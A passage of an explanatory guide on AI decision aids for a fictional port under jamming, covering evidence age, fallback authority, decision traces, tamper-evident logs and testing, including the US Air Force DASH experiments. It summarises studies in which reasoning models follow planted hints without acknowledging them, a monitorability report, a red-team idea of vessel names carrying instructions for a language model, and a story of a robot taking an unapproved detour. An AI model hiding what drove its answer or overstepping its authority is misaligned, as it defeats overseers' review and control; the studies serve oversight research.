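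In a simulation of about 1.2 million decisions, the probabilities were within 0.0019 of those given by the formulas. The simulation used the same assumptions as the formulas, including independent timing, so it confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how a real port would behave. Monzon Baeza is still working on a trial with an operational system.

In the scenario with five required sources, the link accounts for only 13 per cent of the decision age, the reporting intervals for 45 per cent and the corroboration rule for 42 per cent. A buyer who specifies only a fast link could therefore still get stale decisions. If the link delays become ten times as long, however, the mean decision age rises from 4.22 to 11.65 seconds, and the link accounts for nearly half of it.

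Losing a sensor can matter more than its normal role suggests. The two cameras together delay only 2.1 per cent of decisions, but losing the daylight camera makes the evidence too old 62 per cent of the time. Losing the transponder data raises the figure only to 31 per cent. With one source gone, the rule needs all five remaining sources, so a fast camera can no longer replace a slow source. A rule that requires all six sources can't be satisfied after any loss.

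The average age of the evidence can also hide the effect of an intermittent link. When the drone's link works only 70 per cent of the time, the average rises from 4.21 to just 4.81 seconds, but the share of decisions based on evidence that is too old rises from 14 to 24 per cent. A requirement should therefore limit how often the evidence may be too old, not just its average age.

### Making authority depend on age

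The decision point can also require the decision age to be below a limit before it permits the action. Monzon Baeza suggests this as a direction for further work and leaves the limit to policy. At the fictional port, headquarters could base this limit on how far a vessel might have moved. A boat at 30 knots covers about 460 metres in 30 seconds, so the patrol crew could probably still see it. A ship at 10 knots takes 90 seconds to go as far, so the evidence about it could be older.

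As with epochs, the enforcement point should check the age of the evidence just before it transmits the order. The timestamp must record when the sensor observed the vessel, because one added after processing makes the evidence look newer than it is. If jamming blocks satellite navigation, the clocks of sensors that take their time from it may drift apart, and the calculated ages will be wrong without any warning.

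Officers also need to see how old the evidence is. Monzon Baeza proposes dividing its age by the maximum allowed and showing the result beside each track. A value above one means the evidence is too old.

### Fresh data that are false

An age limit doesn't protect against false information. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026), an officer with the call sign "Secret" describes how a Ukrainian unit posed as the operators of Russian drones and sent them false commands. For a time, one command made a drone disconnect from its controller and fall to the ground. Digital signatures can protect orders and lease renewals against this kind of forgery, but they can't stop a crew from broadcasting another ship's identity.

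False data can do more damage than missing data. In *AgentComm-Bench*, Bansal and Gangwani (2026) simulated four agents that pooled their detections. The team scored 95.8 on a scale where 100 means no missed or false detections. Losing messages did not change the score, partly because each agent could already see its own area well, but stale or conflicting data cut it to 14.0. The software kept the highest value that any agent reported for each location, so one false detection could mislead the whole team.

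Requiring two sensors to agree would remove many false detections, but it would also make the evidence older and could hide a boat that only one sensor can see. During jamming, staff may want to accept one sensor so they can act on more recent evidence. An attacker could exploit this by jamming the port's drone and deceiving the remaining sensor. The port could accept one sensor for a hail and still require two for an interception. If only one sensor is available, the officer can send the patrol boat close enough for the crew to look.

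The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 requires security analyses to cover misleading inputs as well as conventional attacks, and recommends that risk analyses include how an adversary is likely to behave.

### Autonomy under packet loss

How well a tool performs without its link depends heavily on what it stores locally. In Bansal and Gangwani's navigation test, a coordinator sent four simulated agents their destinations on a small grid. The agents reached 96.7 per cent of their destinations when communication was perfect, but only 10.0 per cent when 80 per cent of messages were lost. When their information was up to 20 steps out of date, they reached 2.5 per cent, slightly less than the 3.6 per cent reached by agents wandering at random with no messages.

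Sending each message twice raised the result from 10.0 to 21.9 per cent when 80 per cent of messages were lost, because the chance of losing both copies is 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8). This assumes that losses are independent, but a jammer that blocks the whole channel would stop both copies. The test was deliberately harsh, because the agents could learn where to go only from these messages.

*Shepherd Grid Strategy* (Kriuk and Kriuk, 2025) reports much better results from four simulated interceptors chasing one drone. Each interceptor stored the group's formation and predicted the target's movement for itself. Over 100 trials per condition, they caught the drone 85 to 90 per cent of the time with 20 to 40 per cent packet loss, and more than 80 per cent of the time with up to 60 per cent. Success fell sharply at higher losses. The two simulations set different tasks, so their percentages aren't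 comparable, but both suggest storing the essential instructions locally before the link fails.

A local AI model isn't always the best replacement. *UC-PSRO* (2026) tests software that generates courses of action for a simulated swarm. The most robust learned method was trained with missing messages, and its success rate rose from 35 to 62 per cent as message loss increased from zero to 75 per cent. A system that does better with fewer messages is probably using them badly, so this is weak evidence that it copes well with jamming. A simple rule-based controller, which was given the objective's location, succeeded almost every time, although fewer members of the swarm survived. A team should compare any local model with a simple rule before choosing the model.

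In simulations for *TEAR* (2026), delays mostly slowed a remotely operated robot, while severe packet loss also made it fail more often and could leave it following old commands. The paper therefore recommends keeping a model on the robot for when the link is degraded. But an expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error and endanger friendly forces or civilians.

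For the port, this means testing the smaller local model separately and showing on the screen which model is running.

### Stopping, continuing or handing over

Paragraph 209 of JSP 936, which covers behaviour outside the operating scope, requires teams to consider carefully how a system fails. It mentions failing safe, where the system moves to the least harmful condition, often by stopping, and failing operational, where it keeps its essential functions running. The directive leaves the choice to the team, which can decide differently for each function. For example, the fictional aid could keep showing tracks and their ages while withholding recommendations to intercept.

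Stopping when the link fails is the easiest option to test and explain, but it also lets an enemy stop the system by jamming it. Secret's unit found that some Russian drones, when jammed, turned back to the last place they had a good signal. By switching the jammer on and off, the unit kept a drone circling until it ran out of fuel. An attacker who knew that the port stopped all interceptions during an outage would have good reason to jam the link first.

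The Kyiv Independent reports that software on some Russian Geran drones can guide them to a target the pilot has already selected, even after jamming cuts the link. Nobody can then call off the attack if a civilian vehicle arrives. A tool that recommends launching such a weapon should therefore treat the launch as irreversible and apply its strictest limits on data age.

One compromise is to let a device that loses contact continue within narrower limits. In *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, command, legal and safety staff sign the limits before the mission, and the device loses more permissions the longer it is out of contact. It keeps all its pre-authorized permissions for 24 hours, then loses the right to recommend attacks. After 48 hours it may only sense passively and report its status, and after 72 hours it may only protect itself and transmit a beacon. Nobody has built the design,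 and its performance figures are estimates.

A schedule in days may suit unattended ground sensors, but a fast boat can cross the port's approach in 24 minutes. The port could use a schedule like this:

| Time since last contact with headquarters (fictional) | What the officer may still order |
|---|---|
| Up to 6 minutes | Everything in the envelope |
| 6 minutes to 1 hour | Hails, alarms and moving the patrol boat closer; interception only of a boat that has ignored two hails and come within three miles |
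| Over 1 hour | Hails, alarms and moving the patrol boat closer; the port commander decides on interceptions |

The middle row follows from the lease formula. Being unable to stop a boat is far worse when it is already close. If it is a tenth as bad as acting on withdrawn authority, the formula gives about 57 minutes. The change from one row to the next must not depend on the officer noticing the outage. JSP 936 requires monitoring of the operating environment at a suitable rate, and the enforcement point can do part of this by measuring the time since the last signed renewal.

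Handing over to a local commander preserves human judgment when the rules don't cover the situation. Van de Wall, an analyst quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), wrote that lower-level Ukrainian formations routinely take over local air defence and fires, traditionally the job of higher headquarters, because they expect the enemy to keep contesting the air and the radio spectrum. A local commander can see the harbour and question the crews, but may lack headquarters' wider intelligence or not know about the next morning's talks with a neighbouring state.

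The handover needs a grant of authority in advance, with a clear start and end. Otherwise two people may command the same boat, for example if headquarters loses contact with the watch room but can still reach the patrol crew by another radio. Headquarters could stop directing the boat 58 minutes after its last contact with the watch room, and the port commander could take over at 60 minutes. The two-minute gap allows for small differences between their clocks.

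*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) would extend this kind of discretion to machines. In its illustrative story, a ground robot in a communications dead zone takes an unapproved detour to achieve its commander's intent, and the commander approves it afterwards. The story doesn't cover the more difficult case, in which the commander would have refused. Later approval can't serve as authorization, so the commander would need to set limits on such detours beforehand.

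Reconnection is also hazardous, because orders may have queued during the outage. The watch room should receive withdrawals and the current epoch before it transmits any queued orders, and the decision point should recheck each order using fresh evidence. Merging the two sites' logs can wait until both steps are done.

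## Recording the reasoning behind a recommendation

After a night at the fictional port, a reviewer may want to know why the watch stopped one boat and ignored another. Besides the order and the officer's name, the reviewer needs to know what data the aid had at the time, what it did with them, and what the officer saw and did. A trace is the linked record of all this for one recommendation.

Much of this information usually exists, but in separate logs. The machine-learning software logs the model's output, the policy engine logs the rules, and monitoring software logs the state of the network. In *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, Solozobov (2026) calls this the fragmented trace problem. Solozobov surveyed more than 25 logging formats, found none that covered a whole decision, and designed one that does. Nobody has yet reported using it in the field.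 An easy first step is to give each recommendation an identifier that every component copies into its own log.

### What a trace must hold

The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* says that logs record what happened but rarely what the software took into account. It recommends keeping three records: the observed situation with the software's confidence in it, the options with their scores, and the model version in use. The first lets a reviewer tell a poor decision from a sound one based on poor information.

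Solozobov's format adds the other systems involved, any human override, and protected timestamps. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that each record must also include the version of the format it uses. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose also logging prompts and triggered rules, and keeping the logs under the state's control. If only the supplier holds them, a commander may not be able to find out why a model refused a request.

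For a decision support tool, these proposals combine into the following list:

- each input, with its source, the time the sensor observed it and the time it arrived
- the versions of the models, prompts, rules and record format
- each rule that the program evaluated, with the values it used and the result
- the options considered, with their scores, and the reason for dropping any of them
- the uncertainty in the estimates
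- what the officer's screen showed, and for how long
- what the officer did, and any reason the officer gave

Developers can easily forget to record what the screen showed, which can differ from the model's output. An officer who has zoomed in on the tanker berth may never see a warning at the edge of the map. The time a recommendation was on screen is the longest the officer could have spent reading it, but only tests with users can show whether people read it.

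### Finding an error in a trace

This fictional trace covers one interception. The patrol crew expected a grey motorboat and found a fishing boat with a broken radio.

| Part of the trace | Entry (fictional) |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Radar echo: observed 02:14:05, arrived 02:14:06. Shore-camera image of a grey motorboat: observed 02:13:21, arrived 02:14:03. Hails on channels 16 and 12: no answer |
| Versions | Tracking model 3.2, ranking model 5.1, prompt 14, record format 2, authority epoch 7 |
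| Rules, checked at 02:14:08 | Distance 5.2 miles: pass. Two positions under 30 seconds old, with ages of 3 and 5 seconds: pass. Two unanswered hails: pass. Three interceptions left: pass |
| Options | Intercept 0.81, hail again 0.44, refer to headquarters 0.37, keep watching 0.12. Drone inspection dropped: battery charging |
| Uncertainty | Position correct to within 40 metres |
| Stated reasoning | "Two current sensor reports show a motorboat heading for the tanker berth" |
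| Screen | Map and ranked list from 02:14:09; panel with data ages closed |
| Officer | Accepted the interception at 02:14:20 and gave no reason |

The reviewer can check the ages by subtracting the observation times from 02:14:08. The radar echo was 3 seconds old, as recorded in the trace. The camera image was 47 seconds old, but it was recorded as 5 because the program had counted from the image's arrival. With the correct age, the request would have failed the 30-second rule, and the program would have held it until a newer image arrived.

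A boat at 20 knots covers about 480 metres in 47 seconds, so the aid may have matched an image of one boat to the radar echo of another. The trace proves that the timing error occurred, but not that it led to this mix-up. The 40-metre estimate is also unreliable, because it was calculated as if both reports were current. The stated reasoning repeats the mistake in fluent English, so a reviewer who read only that reasoning would have found nothing wrong.

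### Linking a claim to its evidence

A list of inputs doesn't show how they depend on one another. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a model for this in 2013 called PROV. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as an image or a recommendation. An activity is a process that uses or produces entities, and an agent is a person, organisation or program that bears responsibility for an activity. Named relations connect them into a graph. Part of the graph for the interception might read:

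```
wasDerivedFrom(camera_position, camera_image)
wasDerivedFrom(camera_position, radar_echo)
used(track_fusion, camera_position)
used(track_fusion, radar_echo)
wasGeneratedBy(vessel_track, track_fusion)
wasDerivedFrom(recommendation, vessel_track)
wasAssociatedWith(approval, watch_officer)
```

The second line shows another error. A single camera can measure a boat's direction but not its distance, so the software took the distance from the radar. An error in the radar's distance would shift both positions, so the two sensors were not independent, although the envelope requires them to be. The table does not show this because it lists the radar echo and the image as separate inputs.

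The aid can link its stated reasoning to evidence by splitting the reasoning into single claims and storing each as an entity. The claim "heading for the tanker berth" would link to a course estimate, and the estimate to the radar echoes behind it. The aid can then flag on screen any claim without a link. However, a derivation shows only where a claim came from. A model could misread a report that a vessel is harmless, conclude that it is hostile, and still produce a valid link between the two.

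Solozobov points out that PROV also has no classes for the motives behind an action and leaves a model's internal workings outside the graph. Solozobov describes a format for battle-management systems in which each message carries the hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the messages it came from. The format works only if every algorithm communicates through the same message system. At the port, a warning the harbour master gave by telephone would be missing from the chain unless someone typed it in.

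### What different designs prove

A rule-based tool can supply a derivation, which lists the facts and rules that led to its output. *When Not to Automate* (2026) applies this approach to decisions about which office tasks to automate. A fixed formula calculates the score, and a language model only splits job descriptions into tasks and writes a narrative afterwards. Anyone who enters the same inputs gets the same decision. This shows that the decision follows from the recorded inputs and rules, but not that the inputs or rules are right. The language model can still affect the decision, because a different split into tasks would change the formula's inputs.

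Retrieval with citations suits tools that summarise reports. The software searches a library, passes the most relevant passages to a model and cites them in the answer. A logged citation proves that the passage existed and that the software retrieved it. A person still has to check that the passage supports the claim, and a citation can be accurate even when the report it cites is false. Braga and colleagues propose measuring traceability as the share of recommendations that arrive with a complete chain of evidence, which is a useful minimum, although a complete chain can still lead to a bad source.

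An argument graph adds the reasons why evidence supports a claim, and the objections to it. The record described in *TRACE* (2026) holds the claim, its evidence, the warrants that connect them and any unresolved defeaters. At the port, the claim might be that a boat is a threat, the evidence that it ignored two hails, and the warrant that harmless crews usually answer. A defeater is that the radio may be broken, as the fishing boat's was. If the officer had seen this objection, they might have sent the patrol boat for a closer look first. The graph proves that a person or program set out an argument and its weak points, but not that the model ranked the boat highly for those reasons.

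The weakest design is to have a model explain a recommendation after the fact. The Space Review rejects this because a second model produces "a plausible account rather than a true one". A chess experiment in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) supports this concern. Even a random but plausible explanation could make a model less likely to choose the correct move, and explanations that used recognisable chess ideas were not reliably more accurate. An after-the-fact explanation can still suggest what to investigate, as long as the investigator checks it against the data.

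### How far stated reasoning can be trusted

The entries for data and rules record events outside the model, such as the arrival of an image. The model writes its stated reasoning, so that text belongs in the trace as an output, alongside the ranking. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. They usually test this by adding something to the input that could influence the answer and checking whether the stated reasoning mentions it.

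*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with hints towards a wrong answer. One hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, and another to a stolen answer key. Across 41,832 runs, models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. According to a judging model, the working acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases, ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across the 12 models. A second scoring method gave 82.6 per cent for the same cases, so the figure depends a good deal on how the working is scored.

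The lowest rate, 35.5 per cent, was for hints that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. This is a concern for the aid, which might read its own earlier assessment each time it re-ranks a vessel.

Young also searched for keywords in the working and final answers. The working mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of cases, but the final answer did so in only 28.6 per cent. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A navy that stores only the answer would therefore lose much of the evidence that something had swayed the model.

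Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. It tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. When asked whether an Indian river is south of an Argentine salt flat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no, saying that they are in different hemispheres. When asked the reverse, it usually answered no again, saying that "south of" made no sense across continents.

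The share of question pairs with this kind of systematic contradiction ranged from 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Both models are now old. Arcuschin and colleagues also accept that rewording a question may simply lead a model to recall different facts. A team can run the same test on its own tool with little effort by asking which of two vessels is the greater threat, then asking again with the vessels in the opposite order.

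Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. In their tests on three small models, the usual hint test labelled at least 80 per cent of explanations unfaithful. Replacing the written reasoning in those cases with three dots changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, so the reasoning had affected some answers even though it didn't mention the hint. When they sampled 16 explanations per question, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning a hint attributed to a professor at least once. The other two stayed below 50 per cent, and extra samples helped little with less conspicuous hints.

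This is a good argument against dismissing stated reasoning as worthless. It is less helpful to an investigator, because the trace holds only the explanation the officer saw. If that explanation leaves out the deciding factor, it misleads the investigator, whether the omission came from compression or something worse.

Training can improve the match between a model's explanation and what influenced its decision. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted words into questions and recorded whether the insertion changed the model's decision (I = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and whether the explanation mentioned it (M = 1 or 0). For example, adding "secretly" to a story about a man who finishes a colleague's report might change his apparent motive from kindness to taking credit. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between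 I and M over the whole dataset. A model that mentions every insertion scores zero, as does one that mentions none.

Rewarding two small models for mentioning inserted text in their explanations when it changed their decisions, and not otherwise, raised their score from near zero to as much as 0.664. Another form of training taught the models to predict which insertions would change their decisions, but their explanations still didn't mention those insertions. The gains from reward training also carried over poorly between two kinds of insertion, random words and phrases that express a user's opinion. A supplier that advertises faithful explanations should therefore say which influences it tested.

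*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), produced for the UK AI Security Institute in December, found that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI agents are weakening.

### Must every recommendation be explainable?

The UK Ministry of Defence accepts in paragraph 60 of JSP 936 that it can be difficult or impossible to explain how a machine-learning system reached an individual decision. The ministry adds, "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." Testing can establish the overall risk, and people can then judge whether the benefit justifies it. There is a good case for this view, because insisting on explanations could exclude the most accurate tool, and a persuasive but false explanation may do more harm than none.

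The Space Review argues that contracts should require an auditable record of the inputs, the model or rule used, the alternatives and the authority claimed, and that buyers should see this record demonstrated before they accept a system. It objects that no standing requirement of this kind applies to systems that recommend which weapon to use on which target. Wei and Shu similarly want staff to be able to see which model, data and rules shaped an output.

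Test results can't show whether a particular recommendation is right. If a tool identifies targets correctly 98 per cent of the time, about 20 of 1,000 recommendations will be wrong, and the commander can't tell from the percentage which ones. The commander has a legal duty to verify the target in question and can't meet it by relying on the tool's average accuracy.

A reviewer can reconstruct a recommendation without knowing why each weight in a neural network has its value, so the two positions are closer than they appear. The timing error in the fictional trace was found without access to the model's internal workings. JSP 936 also requires teams to record the provenance of data up to the point where the AI receives them. It recommends that models provide explanations and measures of uncertainty suited to each user, and that a relevant expert make additional checks when AI supports important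 or risky decisions.

Supporters of the performance view and their critics still disagree about a recommendation that rests mainly on a pattern only the model can detect. Supporters hold that good test results could justify acting on it, while critics would reply that nobody can review such a recommendation, however complete the log. For strikes, the critics have the better argument. The tool should be used only if it provides a complete trace, and if the trace contains nothing that a person can check against another source, the officer should treat the output as a reason to investigate further. For a choice between supply routes, where mistakes do less harm and results soon become known, tested performance is probably enough.

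### Protecting the log

People have reasons to alter a log after a mistaken strike, and so does an enemy who breaks into the system. A hash chain makes changes detectable. A hash function H turns any data into a short fingerprint, and each entry's fingerprint includes the previous one:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone changes entry 50, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. But anyone who controls the computer could recalculate the chain from entry 50 onwards. A 1999 design by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey makes this harder by changing the secret key after every entry and destroying the old one. An intruder who gains access at entry 100 then can't forge the first 99 without detection. As Solozobov notes, the intruder can still delete entries or add false ones afterwards.

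The port can limit this by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to headquarters. A common type of fingerprint is only 32 bytes, so even a poor link can carry it. During an outage, the watch could copy it to the patrol boat's computer instead. The enforcement point should also hold each order until the log has stored an entry for it, so that no order leaves without a record. These measures do not make the log's contents true, since the chain preserves false and real transponder reports alike.

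Under JSP 936, a model built with classified data must carry at least the same classification as that data, and combining data may raise it. The same logic applies to a trace, so a single intelligence report could make the whole record unavailable to the patrol crew, an allied officer or an outside investigator. When security prevents full visibility, JSP 936 recommends finding another way to give people sufficient understanding.

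One method is to store a secret entry separately and put only its fingerprint in the main trace. A cleared reviewer can then confirm that the entry hasn't changed, and everyone else can see that an entry is missing. The software should add random data to the entry before calculating the fingerprint. Otherwise, an outsider could guess a short entry, such as a ship's name, calculate its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the trace.

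### Logging through an outage

A disconnected site has to store everything itself. Solozobov suggests matching the detail of each record to the stakes, with brief time records for all events, fuller records for a sample of those that cross a threshold, and complete evidence for high-stakes decisions. At the fictional port, 200 complete traces a night at 20 megabytes each would take 4 gigabytes. Four cameras recording at 5 megabits per second for twelve hours would add 108 gigabytes, so together they would fill a two-terabyte disk in about 18 nights.

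The video is worth keeping for at least a few days. If the aid fails to detect a small boat, it produces no recommendation or trace, so the raw recordings are the only evidence. When space runs short, the software should delete the oldest routine video first and keep all records of orders.

After the link returns, the port and headquarters each have a log of the same night. Merging all the entries into a single list sorted by time can mislead. Suppose headquarters withdrew authority to intercept at 02:10, the watch ordered an interception at 02:12, and the withdrawal reached the port at 02:40. In the merged list, the watch appears to have disobeyed, but the port's log shows that the withdrawal arrived 28 minutes after the watch gave the order.

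It is safer to keep both chains unchanged and connect them through the messages that passed between the sites. Headquarters must have sent a message before the port received it, whatever the two clocks read. If no message connects two events, the reviewer has to order them by their recorded times, and should treat the gap between those times as uncertain by at least the possible difference between the clocks. A jump in either log's entry numbers shows that entries are missing.

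### Replaying a recommendation

The replay test checks whether a trace is complete enough to use. A reviewer who was not on watch loads the recorded inputs and versions into a separate copy of the system and compares its output with the original recommendation. The rules and any optimiser should normally give exactly the same output. A language model may not, so the reviewer can run it 20 times and report how often it repeats the original recommendation.

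If a replay gives a different result, either an input is missing, a version has changed or the model can give different outputs for the same input. It is hard to tell which when the model is hosted. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent in an earlier study. The possible reasons Young listed were an unannounced update, more explicit hints and a different judge. Wei and Shu propose that the state control when versions change and keep the right to return to an old one. For replay, the navy also needs a stored copy of each model it has used, or a supplier that is required to keep those models running.

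A matching result shows that the trace is sufficient, not that the recommendation was right. The reviewer can learn more by changing one input at a time. For example, if the reviewer enters the camera image's true age, the program at the port should hold the request. The same method can test stated reasoning. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model reports how much each factor influenced its answer, and a verifier alters a factor to see whether the answer changes. For the interception, the reviewer could change the course input so that the boat is heading away from the tanker berth. If the aid still recommends interception, the course probably mattered less than the stated reasoning suggests.

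This test can miss a factor's influence when two factors would each have been enough. If the course and the ignored hails would each have justified interception, removing only one would not change the recommendation, so the reviewer should also try removing both together.

The navy could replay a random sample of 50 traces each month and count the failures. Even if all 50 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Strikes are rare and serious enough to justify replaying the trace of every one.

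## Testing the tool and the people who use it

The 6 per cent bound on failed replays comes from a formula that also sets the size of most other trials. If a tool fails with probability q, it gets through n independent trials without failing with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper bound on q at 95 per cent confidence is the value at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

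After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1 per cent. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies this formula in reverse. To show that an AI system's error rate is below q, someone has to check about 3/q outputs and find no errors.

### Dividing the scope into conditions

The bound holds only for the mix of conditions in the trials. If the fictional port team ran 30 of its 300 trials with the headquarters link down, the bound under link loss is about 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent overall.

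The team might divide its scope by time of day (day or night), visibility (clear, hazy or just below the one-mile limit), sensors (all working or cameras lost), link (up or down) and traffic (light or heavy). That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. Running 300 trials in each would take 14,400 trials, which is too many to carry out by sailing boats past a harbour.

Not every claim needs to be tested in every combination. If the detection software runs in the watch room, the link shouldn't affect whether it finds a boat, so detection trials need only 24 combinations. Recordings and simulations can cover most of these, as long as the team repeats a few with real boats to check that the results agree. The combinations where a failure would do the most harm, such as a crowded approach at night with the cameras lost, should get the full 300 trials even if they are rare. For the others,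 the team can run fewer trials and report the weaker bound.

Setting many bounds makes it more likely that at least one is wrong. With ten conditions, each with a bound set at 95 per cent confidence, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach 40 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that all ten bounds hold, the team needs about 530 clean trials per condition.

A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good tools. A tool that fails 0.5 per cent of the time fails half as often as a 1 per cent limit allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A test of 1,000 trials that allows up to four failures supports the same claim, and this tool would pass it 44 per cent of the time. The team has to fix the number of trials and permitted failures beforehand, because otherwise it could keep testing until the result happened to look good.

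The formula also assumes independent trials, but 300 camera frames of the same boat are far from independent. Suppose the team takes ten readings from each of 30 approaches, with a correlation of 0.5 between readings from the same approach. The 300 readings are then equivalent to about 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 55 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 to about 5 per cent.

### Repeat runs, attacks and updates

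A tester who runs a language model twenty times, as in the replay test, can still miss an occasional error. If the model recommends the wrong action for a particular vessel in 5 per cent of runs, the tester has a 36 per cent chance of never seeing the error in twenty runs. The tester would need 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

Repeat runs don't replace new cases. Testing the model 20 times on each of 15 vessels gives good evidence about those 15 but little about any others. The team should report both the average accuracy and the share of cases the model got right every time. A model that averages 90 per cent might always fail on the same tenth of vessels, which the team may be able to identify and exclude from the scope. It might instead fail one time in ten on every vessel, in which case changing the scope won't help.

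Rewording the input can also change the advice. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth asked five models for free-text advice in a simulated crisis. All five gave substantively different answers between runs. For most of the models, rephrasing the prompt without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the models' built-in randomness did. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) put five models in charge of simulated nations and found that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Much more capable models have since replaced these, so the results don't describe current tools, but they are a reason to repeat the tests.

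Random trials can't establish how often an attacker will succeed, because an attacker looks for cases where the tool fails. Testing for this requires a red team, a group that tries to defeat the tool. At the fictional port, the team might follow closely behind a ferry, broadcast another ship's identity, or send out a vessel name that contains instructions for a language model. For the result to be useful, the team has to report what it knew, how long it had and what finally worked. A failure to defeat the tool is weak evidence that it is secure if the team had only one afternoon and no access to it.

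The team must also test on data unlike the training set. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes an earlier targeting system that was trained on sensor data from one vantage point and performed badly from another. If the port team sets aside a random tenth of its images for testing, most of them will closely resemble training images, so it is better to hold back all the images from one winter, camera position or type of boat. Published test cases may also have been in a language model's training data. In an experiment on checking financial briefs, Lijo avoided this by using company filings made after the models' training data were collected.

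After an update, the team should rerun the old cases and compare the results case by case, because the totals can hide new errors. If the old version got 970 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 975, the update may have fixed 25 cases and broken 20. If most of those 20 involve small boats at night, the new version could be worse on the cases that matter. The test set should also contain some cases the developers have never seen, because they tend to tune the tool to any case they know about.

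### The US Air Force's planning experiments

The best-known public trials of military planning aids are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. At each two-week event in Las Vegas, software teams build tools for one step of battle management while military operators work through simulated problems. In 2026 a larger event, MASH, combined the steps from the first three sprints.

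| Event | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | List the possible actions against a target or other object | Teams with tools decided seven times faster | Machine errors "on par" with human errors |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Tools: 10 options in about 8 seconds. People: 3 in 16 minutes | Accuracy officially "on par", but some options unworkable |
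| DASH 3, September 2025 | Produce full courses of action | Tools: under a minute. People: about 19 minutes | Best tool: 97% viable. People: 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three steps in sequence | One officer's team did five or six tasks in the time of one | No error rates published |

DASH 1 compared how people performed with and without the tools, which is the comparison that matters for decision support. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that battle managers first worked unaided, then faced similar scenarios with the tools. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice. If half the crews had started with the tools, the analysts could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the tools.

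The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* describes the software used in DASH 2 as equal to people in accuracy. But Maj. Gen. Robert Claude told reporters that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor that didn't suit the weather. Both accounts could be true if the human plans had errors too.

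The volume of output makes such errors harder to catch. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent one second on each solution would need more than 100 minutes to review one company's set. The Department of War reported that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 per cent. A bad update could lower that share by as much.

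The 97 per cent result from DASH 3, reported in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, is the most impressive and the easiest to misread. It belongs to the best of several tools, whose developers had cleaned every spreadsheet and translated the briefing documents into a form the software could use. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told Breaking Defense in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the scenario had deliberately taken the human participants outside their normal training. They were also using unfamiliar, unclassified data, and one had only two years' training. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

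The official account doesn't give the number of plans behind the percentages. If the best tool produced 32 viable plans out of 33, its true rate could be as low as 84 per cent. Picking the best performer also exaggerates the result. If seven tools each had a true rate of 90 per cent and produced 33 plans, the chance of at least one scoring 97 per cent or better by luck would be 66 per cent. Retesting only the winning tool on new problems would remove that effect.

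In MASH, errors can pass from one step to the next. If each of three tools were right 90 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the sequence would be right only 73 per cent of the time. Henley (2026) reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that operators tested the tools' decision logic and that the quality of plans improved in the second week. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

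Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that a later 2026 sprint changed the rules of engagement partway through a scenario. This is an important test for any tool with an authority envelope, because recommendations that were permitted a minute earlier may now be forbidden. The article describes measurements of each run but gives no accuracy figures.

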